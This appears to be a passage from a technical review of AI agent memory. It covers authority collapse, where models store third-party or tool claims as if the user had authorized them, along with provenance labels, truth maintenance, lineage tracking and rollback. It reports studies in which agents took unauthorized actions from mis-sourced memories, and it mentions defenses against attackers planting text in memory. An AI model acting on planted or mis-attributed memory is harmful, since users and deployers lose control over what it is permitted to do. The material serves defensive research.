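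The experimenters built 350 such pairs from 50 customer-service conversations. Within each pair, the claim and later task were the same and only the source differed. Besides third-party reports, the sources included an assistant's suggestion that the user never accepted and an outside procedure that could be mistaken for the user's standing rule.

Shah and Kathrotia cite the main result of Zhan and colleagues as authority collapse in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. The "memory systems" were seven memory-writing prompts, each combined with seven models. Zhan and colleagues adapted five of the prompts from Mem0, LangMem, Graphiti and Letta and wrote the other two, so they did not run the products themselves.

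The count is also a poor guide to frequency, because one collapse in 350 cases was enough for a combination to be counted. The average collapse rate was 17.8 percent, and rates among the 48 ranged from 2.6 to 44.3 percent. In the remaining combination, GPT-5.5 with one of the Mem0 prompts, the model stored none of the 350 claims, so it could not store one without its limits.

Omission lowered the average elsewhere too. The models left out 74.0 percent of the claims, stored 17.8 percent without their limits and stored 8.2 percent with them, so more than two thirds of the stored claims had lost their limits. When the prompt required the model to store the claim, the collapse rate rose to 55.8 percent. Adding an instruction to preserve who had made the claim and whether the user had agreed cut the rate to 9.9 percent.

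### Authority labels

Zhan and colleagues then gave agents one memory and a task that depended on it. The memory's source permitted the action in half of the cases. Some memories were labeled "authorized" if they came from the user, "attested" if they came from the assistant and "unendorsed" if they came from a tool.

| What the agent saw | Took the action when not permitted | Took the action when permitted |
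|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim with a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Claim with its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim with a correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Source in words and a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Agents given only the claim could not tell good memories from bad ones, and the general warning made them act less often on both. Kwon found the same problem in the access-control tests. An instruction to distrust memory stopped the wrong grants, but the agents then referred every request to a person, even when the memory was right. A milder tag, "unverified", had no effect on two of the five models.

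The labels worked much better than stating the source in words, but only the labels came with a rule explaining what each one allowed. A plain sentence with the same rule might work nearly as well, especially since So and colleagues found that an owner's name inside the sentence protected logins better than a tag at the end of the line.

Shah and Kathrotia tested stored labels in one complete system, where Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the memories and acted on them. Qwen3.7-Max traced each memory to a message, and a program assigned the label according to who or what had produced that message. Storing the labels reduced unauthorized actions from 59 of 350 cases to none, while permitted actions stayed about the same (139 and 140). Other models might do worse, since GPT-5.4 mini still took the action in 33.1 percent of the single-memory test cases that did not permit it, despite correct labels.

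The labels also could not restore claims that the software had never stored. This is one reason the complete system carried out only 40 percent of the permitted actions.

A label records what a source may authorize, not whether the claim is true. Accepting a customer's word for their home city is reasonable, but the same policy would also treat "I'm an administrator" as authorized if Alice said it, even though only the company can decide her clearance. Zhan and colleagues leave the policy to whoever deploys the agent, and a real policy would need different rules for different kinds of claim.

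### What a memory record needs

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, list the information that a memory should carry:

- the type of source and the evidence itself
- the agent that wrote the memory, and when
- what the agent did to the evidence, such as summarizing it, merging it or drawing an inference
- how confident the agent was
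- later changes, including whether the evidence still holds and whether something newer has replaced it

The record for the peanut allergy could cite the parent's message about the school trip as evidence and mark the allergy as "inferred" by the assistant. Anyone who opened the message would see that the parent never said whose allergy it was, and the "inferred" label would give them more reason to open it.

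The survey rates seven memory systems, including MemGPT and Mem0. All seven keep at least some information about how a memory was written and retrieved, but none fully handles conflicts between memories or checks them against evidence. The ratings are the survey's own, and no independent second rater assessed the systems.

They also distinguish whether a memory influenced an agent from whether evidence supported that memory. A log can show that an agent read the lamp rule and then stopped beside the vase, which is evidence that the rule influenced the agent, but the pencil run shows that the rule had no support. A system that records only which memories an agent used can help explain a mistake afterward, but it doesn't help the agent avoid one.

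Shah and Kathrotia add that the surrounding software should write the record, because a model may misreport what it read. The record should also include a hash of the source passage, so that later changes to the passage can be detected. In a test, they injected faults into 120 runs and traced them back through such records. They found the exact step in 98.3 percent of runs, but in only 48.3 percent when the records lacked the fields that connect each output to its inputs. They designed both the faults and the records, so ordinary mistakes would probably be harder to trace.

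The system also has to preserve labels and links every time it rewrites a memory. If a summary combines a user's instruction with text from a web page, the cautious choice is to give the whole summary the web page's label, but then the agent can't act on the instruction either. Zhan and colleagues tried this kind of labeling, and it cut permitted actions to 5.1 percent. Shah and Kathrotia suggest recording the source of each claim separately, or writing separate summaries of trusted and untrusted material.

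### When the source does not settle the matter

A link works only while its source exists, so Shah and Kathrotia propose keeping a transcript for as long as any memory depends on it. This can conflict with a user's wish to delete a conversation. If a memory remains after its conversation is deleted, as Claude's memories do, nobody can check it against the original words.

The source may also contain the same error as the memory. In the hospital example, an agent would have to read the run's code, not only its result, to find the miscount. Programmers can often test stored code before reusing it. Shah and Kathrotia note that web and office tasks usually have no equivalent test, and they leave open how to check whether those memories are true.

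An agent can misread a memory even when the memory and its source are both correct. In a retail task, the agent had a memory that a customer could change the items in a pending order only once. It concluded that other details, such as the address, could change several times. It updated the address on file, then changed it back at the customer's request, and failed the task. Checking the source would have confirmed the memory but might not have corrected the agent's misreading.

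Finally, the agent has to open the source. WikiTrace instructed the agent to make checks before its first action, but the software did not enforce this, and in most runs of the text simulations the agent opened no sources. A stricter system could block important actions until the agent has read the evidence. This requirement would also have to cover memories that look reliable, because the lamp rule came from successful runs and no failed action prompted the agent to recheck it.

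## Retracting a wrong entry and what was built on it

A link from a lesson to its source lets an agent check the lesson before using it. When a source turns out to be wrong, the agent can follow these links in reverse to find what else depends on it. Programs that automatically withdrew conclusions drawn from a wrong source date back almost fifty years.

### Truth maintenance systems

A truth maintenance system stores the reasons for each of a program's beliefs and withdraws a conclusion when its reasons fail. Doyle (1977) described an early one in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*. *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems* explains how two programs split the work. An inference engine draws conclusions and reports the premises behind each one. The truth maintenance system only stores these reasons, called justifications, and labels each belief IN (currently supported)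 or OUT (unsupported).

Suppose a program that plans a data export holds five beliefs:

| Belief | Justification |
|---|---|
| A. Customer records are in `crm_old`, a read-only archive | Assumption |
| B. Company policy gives scripts read-only accounts | Assumption |
| C. The nightly export should use `crm_old` | A |
| D. The export script needs only a read-only account | C, or separately B |
| E. The export must convert `crm_old`'s date format | C |

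Somebody then discovers that A is false. The relabeling follows the steps in *Truth-Maintenance Procedure*:

1. The system collects A and everything that depends on it, directly or indirectly, which gives A, C, D and E.
2. It clears the labels of all four.
3. For each one, it looks for a justification whose premises are all IN. A no longer has any. C depends only on A, and E depends only on C, so all three become OUT.
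4. D has lost one reason, but B is still IN, so D becomes IN again.

Clearing the labels first prevents beliefs from supporting only each other. Suppose the program had written documentation based on C, and later recorded the documentation as another reason for C. With the old labels in place, C and the documentation would support each other, and both would stay accepted after A was removed. The hospital agent's memory had this problem when two copies of one miscount seemed to confirm each other.

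The system keeps withdrawn beliefs and their justifications, so if A turns out to be true, it can restore C and E without new reasoning. Doyle's system also used justifications to trace a contradiction back to the assumptions behind it, so the program could revise one of those assumptions instead of undoing its latest choice.

Johan de Kleer's assumption-based truth maintenance system, published in 1986, stores with each belief the sets of assumptions that would support it. If either A or B alone is enough to support D, then D has the sets {A} and {B}, and dropping A only requires ignoring every set that contains it. However, the number of sets can grow exponentially.

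Both designs require the inference engine to report the premises it used. A rule-based program can do this because each rule lists its premises, but a language model's output doesn't include such a list.

### Recording lineage for agents

Research on agents addresses provenance much more often than rollback. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, 153 concerned provenance and only 27 offered any form of rollback. None of them reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

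PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, provides a common vocabulary for provenance. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process, and an agent is a person or program responsible for an activity. The relation "used" connects an activity to its inputs, and "wasGeneratedBy" connects an entity to the activity that produced it. For example, a table of growth figures was generated by a calculation, which used a revenue table.

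*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds prompts, model calls and responses to this vocabulary, so a model's decisions appear in the same graph as ordinary data. Its example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a physics model predicts the results of several settings, and an AI agent chooses among them. Each choice influences the next one. If the choice for layer 2 was wrong, a query can trace it back to the prompt, scores and sensor data, and forward to the decisions it influenced.

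In this case the forward search would return every later layer, so lineage would do little to reduce how much needs repair. Souza and colleagues demonstrated the queries on a workflow that imitates the printer's, but did not measure how well the queries locate errors.

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a similar record for agent memory, designed to defend against attackers who plant text in it. Its digital signatures prove who wrote an entry, which helps little when a legitimate writer makes a mistake. The lineage fields are more useful here because they list each entry's parent entries, with a weight from 0 to 1 that estimates how much each parent influenced it.

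Deleting an entry leaves the original in the log and adds a marker, called a tombstone, that gives the reason for the deletion. Software could compare new entries with deleted ones, which might catch a wrong lesson that an agent relearns from its old runs.

### Eight artifacts and one bad table

Suppose an agent is preparing a company's budget and produces eight artifacts. The costs here are invented.

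| Artifact | Made from | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sorted survey responses | Customer survey | 10 |
| 2. Survey summary | 1 | 6 |
| 3. Revenue table | Accounting spreadsheet | 2 |
| 4. Growth figures | 3 | 1 |
| 5. Staffing plan | 2 | 8 |
| 6. Growth chart | 4 | 1 |
| 7. Budget proposal | 2 and 4 | 5 |
| 8. Email to the finance director | 7 | 1 |

After the agent has sent the email, somebody notices that the revenue table has the columns for two years swapped. The repair goes as follows:

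1. Mark the revenue table as wrong.
2. Follow the links forward to the growth figures, the chart, the proposal and the email.
3. Stop agents from using the stored versions of these artifacts.
4. Read the spreadsheet again, then rebuild the growth figures, the chart and the proposal. The proposal can reuse the survey summary.
5. Send the finance director a correction.

This takes 2 + 1 + 1 + 5 + 1 = 10 model calls, compared with 34 for starting over. Rerunning everything from the revenue table onward would take 18, because it would also redo the staffing plan.

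The repair can sometimes stop early. If the new growth figures match the old ones, the chart and the proposal can stay as they are. A match is easy to check for numbers but harder for prose, because a model rarely words a paragraph the same way twice.

The budget proposal does not survive, because it needed both of its parents, while belief D survived because either of its two reasons was enough. A plain list of parents doesn't record this difference, so the safe choice is to withdraw any artifact with a wrong parent and then check whether the remaining parents are enough.

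### What selective repair saves

*REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the savings from selective rerunning when a user's instructions or an intermediate result changed partway through a job. On two agent frameworks, selective rerunning used 40.6 to 56.0 percent fewer model calls than a full restart, and 31.3 to 43.6 percent fewer than rerunning everything after the first conflict. The output always matched that of a full restart. On the framework where calls fell by 40.6 percent, though, token use fell by only 7.9 percent.

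The savings also depend on how the work branches. Qi and colleagues examined 20 revisions from real coding sessions and found only six that seemed to leave a separate branch untouched. Ten mainly required rerunning everything after a certain point. The researchers did not choose the sample to estimate how common each kind is.

Long-term memory needs a similar repair. *MemoRepair* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) withdraws every artifact derived from a corrected entry before rebuilding any of them. A rebuilt artifact returns to use only if it passes validation and any other repaired artifacts it needs are ready too. Six existing memory systems, including Mem0, left 69.8 to 94.3 percent of affected artifacts available after a source was deleted, corrected or made obsolete. MemoRepair left none, which its design guarantees when the record of what was derived from each entry is complete.

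Restoring the artifacts was harder. After corrections, MemoRepair restored 45.1 percent of the descendants it had a method for repairing in one set of tasks and 33.1 percent in another. Attempting every possible repair restored only slightly more, 48.8 and 35.6 percent, and MemoRepair used 57 and 76 percent of the resources that took. Most of the affected artifacts therefore stayed out of use, which is safer than leaving them wrong but still a loss.

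Missing links do disproportionate damage. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1 percent of the lineage links, 17.7 percent of the affected artifacts stayed in use. With 5 percent removed, 61.8 percent did. A missing link can hide everything beyond it. If an artifact depends on the wrong entry through a single chain of *n* links, and each link is missing with probability *p*, the repair overlooks it with probability

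1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For a chain of 19 links, this gives about 17 percent when *p* is 0.01 and 62 percent when *p* is 0.05, both close to the measured results. The real graphs probably had chains of different lengths, but the calculation shows how a nearly complete record can still miss many artifacts.

### Deciding which inputs are parents

Complete lineage is hard to obtain because a model may draw on anything in its context window. Ouyang and Hou describe three ways to assign parents:

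- Count every entry the agent retrieved as a parent, with a weight of 1.
- Ask another model to score how much each retrieved entry influenced the new one.
- Measure the model's attention to each entry, meaning how much its internal calculations draw on that text. This requires access to the model's internals.

Counting every retrieved entry as a source of what the agent writes next marks too many entries for repair. If the revenue table was still in the context window when the agent wrote the staffing plan, the plan counts as derived from the table even if the agent didn't use it, and the repair takes 18 calls instead of 10. In a memory that has grown for months, with perhaps twenty old entries in view for each new one, almost everything could soon count as derived from a single mistake.

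Even this method can miss parents. By default, Ouyang and Hou's software uses only the results of the latest search, so it could miss an entry that an earlier search placed in the context window.

Using a model to score an entry's parents reduces false links but can drop real ones. For example, a budget proposal might recommend expanding a division because of a wrong growth figure, without quoting the figure. If the model scores that link too low, the link is dropped and the proposal stays in use after the figure is retracted.

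Long chains also make an error harder to trace. Ouyang and Hou simulated scores that start at 0.9 and fall by 30 percent with each step, giving about 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. If the software counts only scores above 0.3, it follows the error through four steps and loses it at the fifth. They chose these scores, so the simulation shows how a threshold can fail but not how often.

In the budget example, a false link wastes eight model calls, but a missed link leaves the company with a wrong budget. When the result matters, it therefore makes sense to count every input as a possible parent and use the scores to decide what to check first. Wang and colleagues' survey of agent provenance similarly uses "candidate" links for text that may have contributed to a claim but has not been shown to support it.

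Software can avoid some of the guessing by recording what each step reads. REVISE records individual fields, so a change to `plan.budget` does not affect a step that read only the plan's dates. But if the software pastes the whole plan into a step's prompt, a change to any field could affect that step. When REVISE lacks these detailed records, it restarts the whole workflow, which is safe but repeats more work.

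### Finding the entry to retract

Users usually notice a wrong answer rather than the entry that caused it. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could find the cause of each of 160 failures from four memory systems. Human annotators had identified the faulty operation in each case, such as an extraction that dropped a detail or a search that missed the right entry.

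MemTrace records every operation with its inputs and outputs. It starts from the messages most likely to contain the fact needed for the answer, then follows that fact forward until an operation loses or changes it. A variant searches the log for relevant text instead of following links. The table gives the results with GPT-5.4.

| Method | Faulty operation found | Tokens per failure |
|---|---|---|
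| Reading the log all at once | 18.75% | 1.17 million |
| Following the links | 38.13% | 1.88 million |
| Searching the log | 46.25% | 0.30 million |

Following the links worked slightly better than searching on Mem0 (59 against 55 percent), where more errors arise when the system writes or updates memories. On EverMemOS, following the links found only 7.5 percent of the faults, compared with 35 percent for searching. MemTrace also had the right answer to each question, which a user may not know.

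Even the better method was wrong more than half the time, so its output works better as a list of suspects for a person to check than as a trigger for automatic deletion. The diagnoses can still help developers fix the cause. Mem0's score rose from 59.1 to 66.7 percent when Deng and colleagues used the diagnoses to rewrite its prompts, but rewriting the prompts without the diagnoses lowered the score to 44.7 percent.

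One fault found in Mem0 was an update that changed a memory's date but not its content. Errors of this kind misled models in Hu and Ramachandran's tests.

### Rolling back the whole memory

Rolling the memory back to a version from before the error removes the error and every entry built on it, even if nobody recorded which entries those were. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a copy of the whole memory after every write and lets users request a rollback in ordinary language, such as "undo the update about the Paris trip". The software compares the request with short descriptions of what changed in each version, picks a version and restores it.

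ChronoMem picked the right version in only 20.5 percent of cases on LoCoMo, a set of long conversations. For MemoryAgentBench, a set of tasks with frequent updates, the paper reports 33.4 percent in its table but 39.4 percent in its text.

Rollback still produced better answers than the alternatives. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The LoCoMo score measures word overlap with the right answer, and the other score is accuracy.

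| Method | LoCoMo | MemoryAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore later information | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Same instruction, with the full history | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Search for relevant entries, without rollback | 28.9% | 35.5% |
| ChronoMem | 36.1% | 53.8% |

Removing later information clearly worked better than telling the model to ignore it. ChronoMem can give a right answer from a wrong version because nearby versions often contain the same facts. But choosing the wrong version can do lasting harm, since ChronoMem deletes all later versions after a rollback. Going back too far removes good entries, and not going back far enough leaves the error in place. Showing the user the chosen version before restoring it would prevent some of these mistakes.

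Restoring the right version of the whole memory still removes good entries. Suppose an assistant stores the false peanut allergy on 1 March and adds 60 more entries by 20 March, three of them based on the allergy. Returning to the memory of 28 February removes all four wrong entries, but also 57 good ones. Anthropic's version histories instead leave wrong entries behind, because restoring one entry does not change the three based on it.

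The assistant could recover the good entries by processing the March conversations again, if it still has them. But those conversations may contain answers based on the allergy, which could put the allergy back into memory. In the twelve-turn experiment, repairing only the memory also left some of the error's effect in the conversation.

### Emails that rollback cannot unsend

Restoring a memory or rebuilding a budget proposal does not unsend an email, and Su and colleagues explicitly exclude such outside effects. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026) describes SagaLLM, a system that pairs the steps of a workflow with recovery actions. A refund can reverse a payment, but the best recovery action for an email is usually to send a correction, and the finance director may already have acted on the wrong budget by then.

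Rerunning a workflow can also repeat its external actions, such as sending an email. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends giving each of these actions an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same across retries. If an agent crashes after sending an email but before recording that it did, the mail system can use the key to detect the retry and avoid sending the email again. A corrected email needs a new key, or the mail system could treat it as a retry of the original and not send it.

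It is safer to delay an action until the software has checked the work behind it. REVISE holds back external actions until it confirms that none of their inputs have changed, but this helps only if someone has already corrected the faulty input.

*Structure Before Intelligence* (Acharya, Al Amin and Qin, 2026) tested stronger checks on 60 cases from two scientific workflows with injected faults. The system released 37 invalid results when it used fixed rules without extra validation, and none when it validated every result. When it used estimated risk to decide what to validate, it also released no invalid results and needed 31 percent fewer checks, but it released somewhat fewer correct results. If evidence against a result arrives after its release, the system records a retraction but still counts the result as released, since someone may already have used it.
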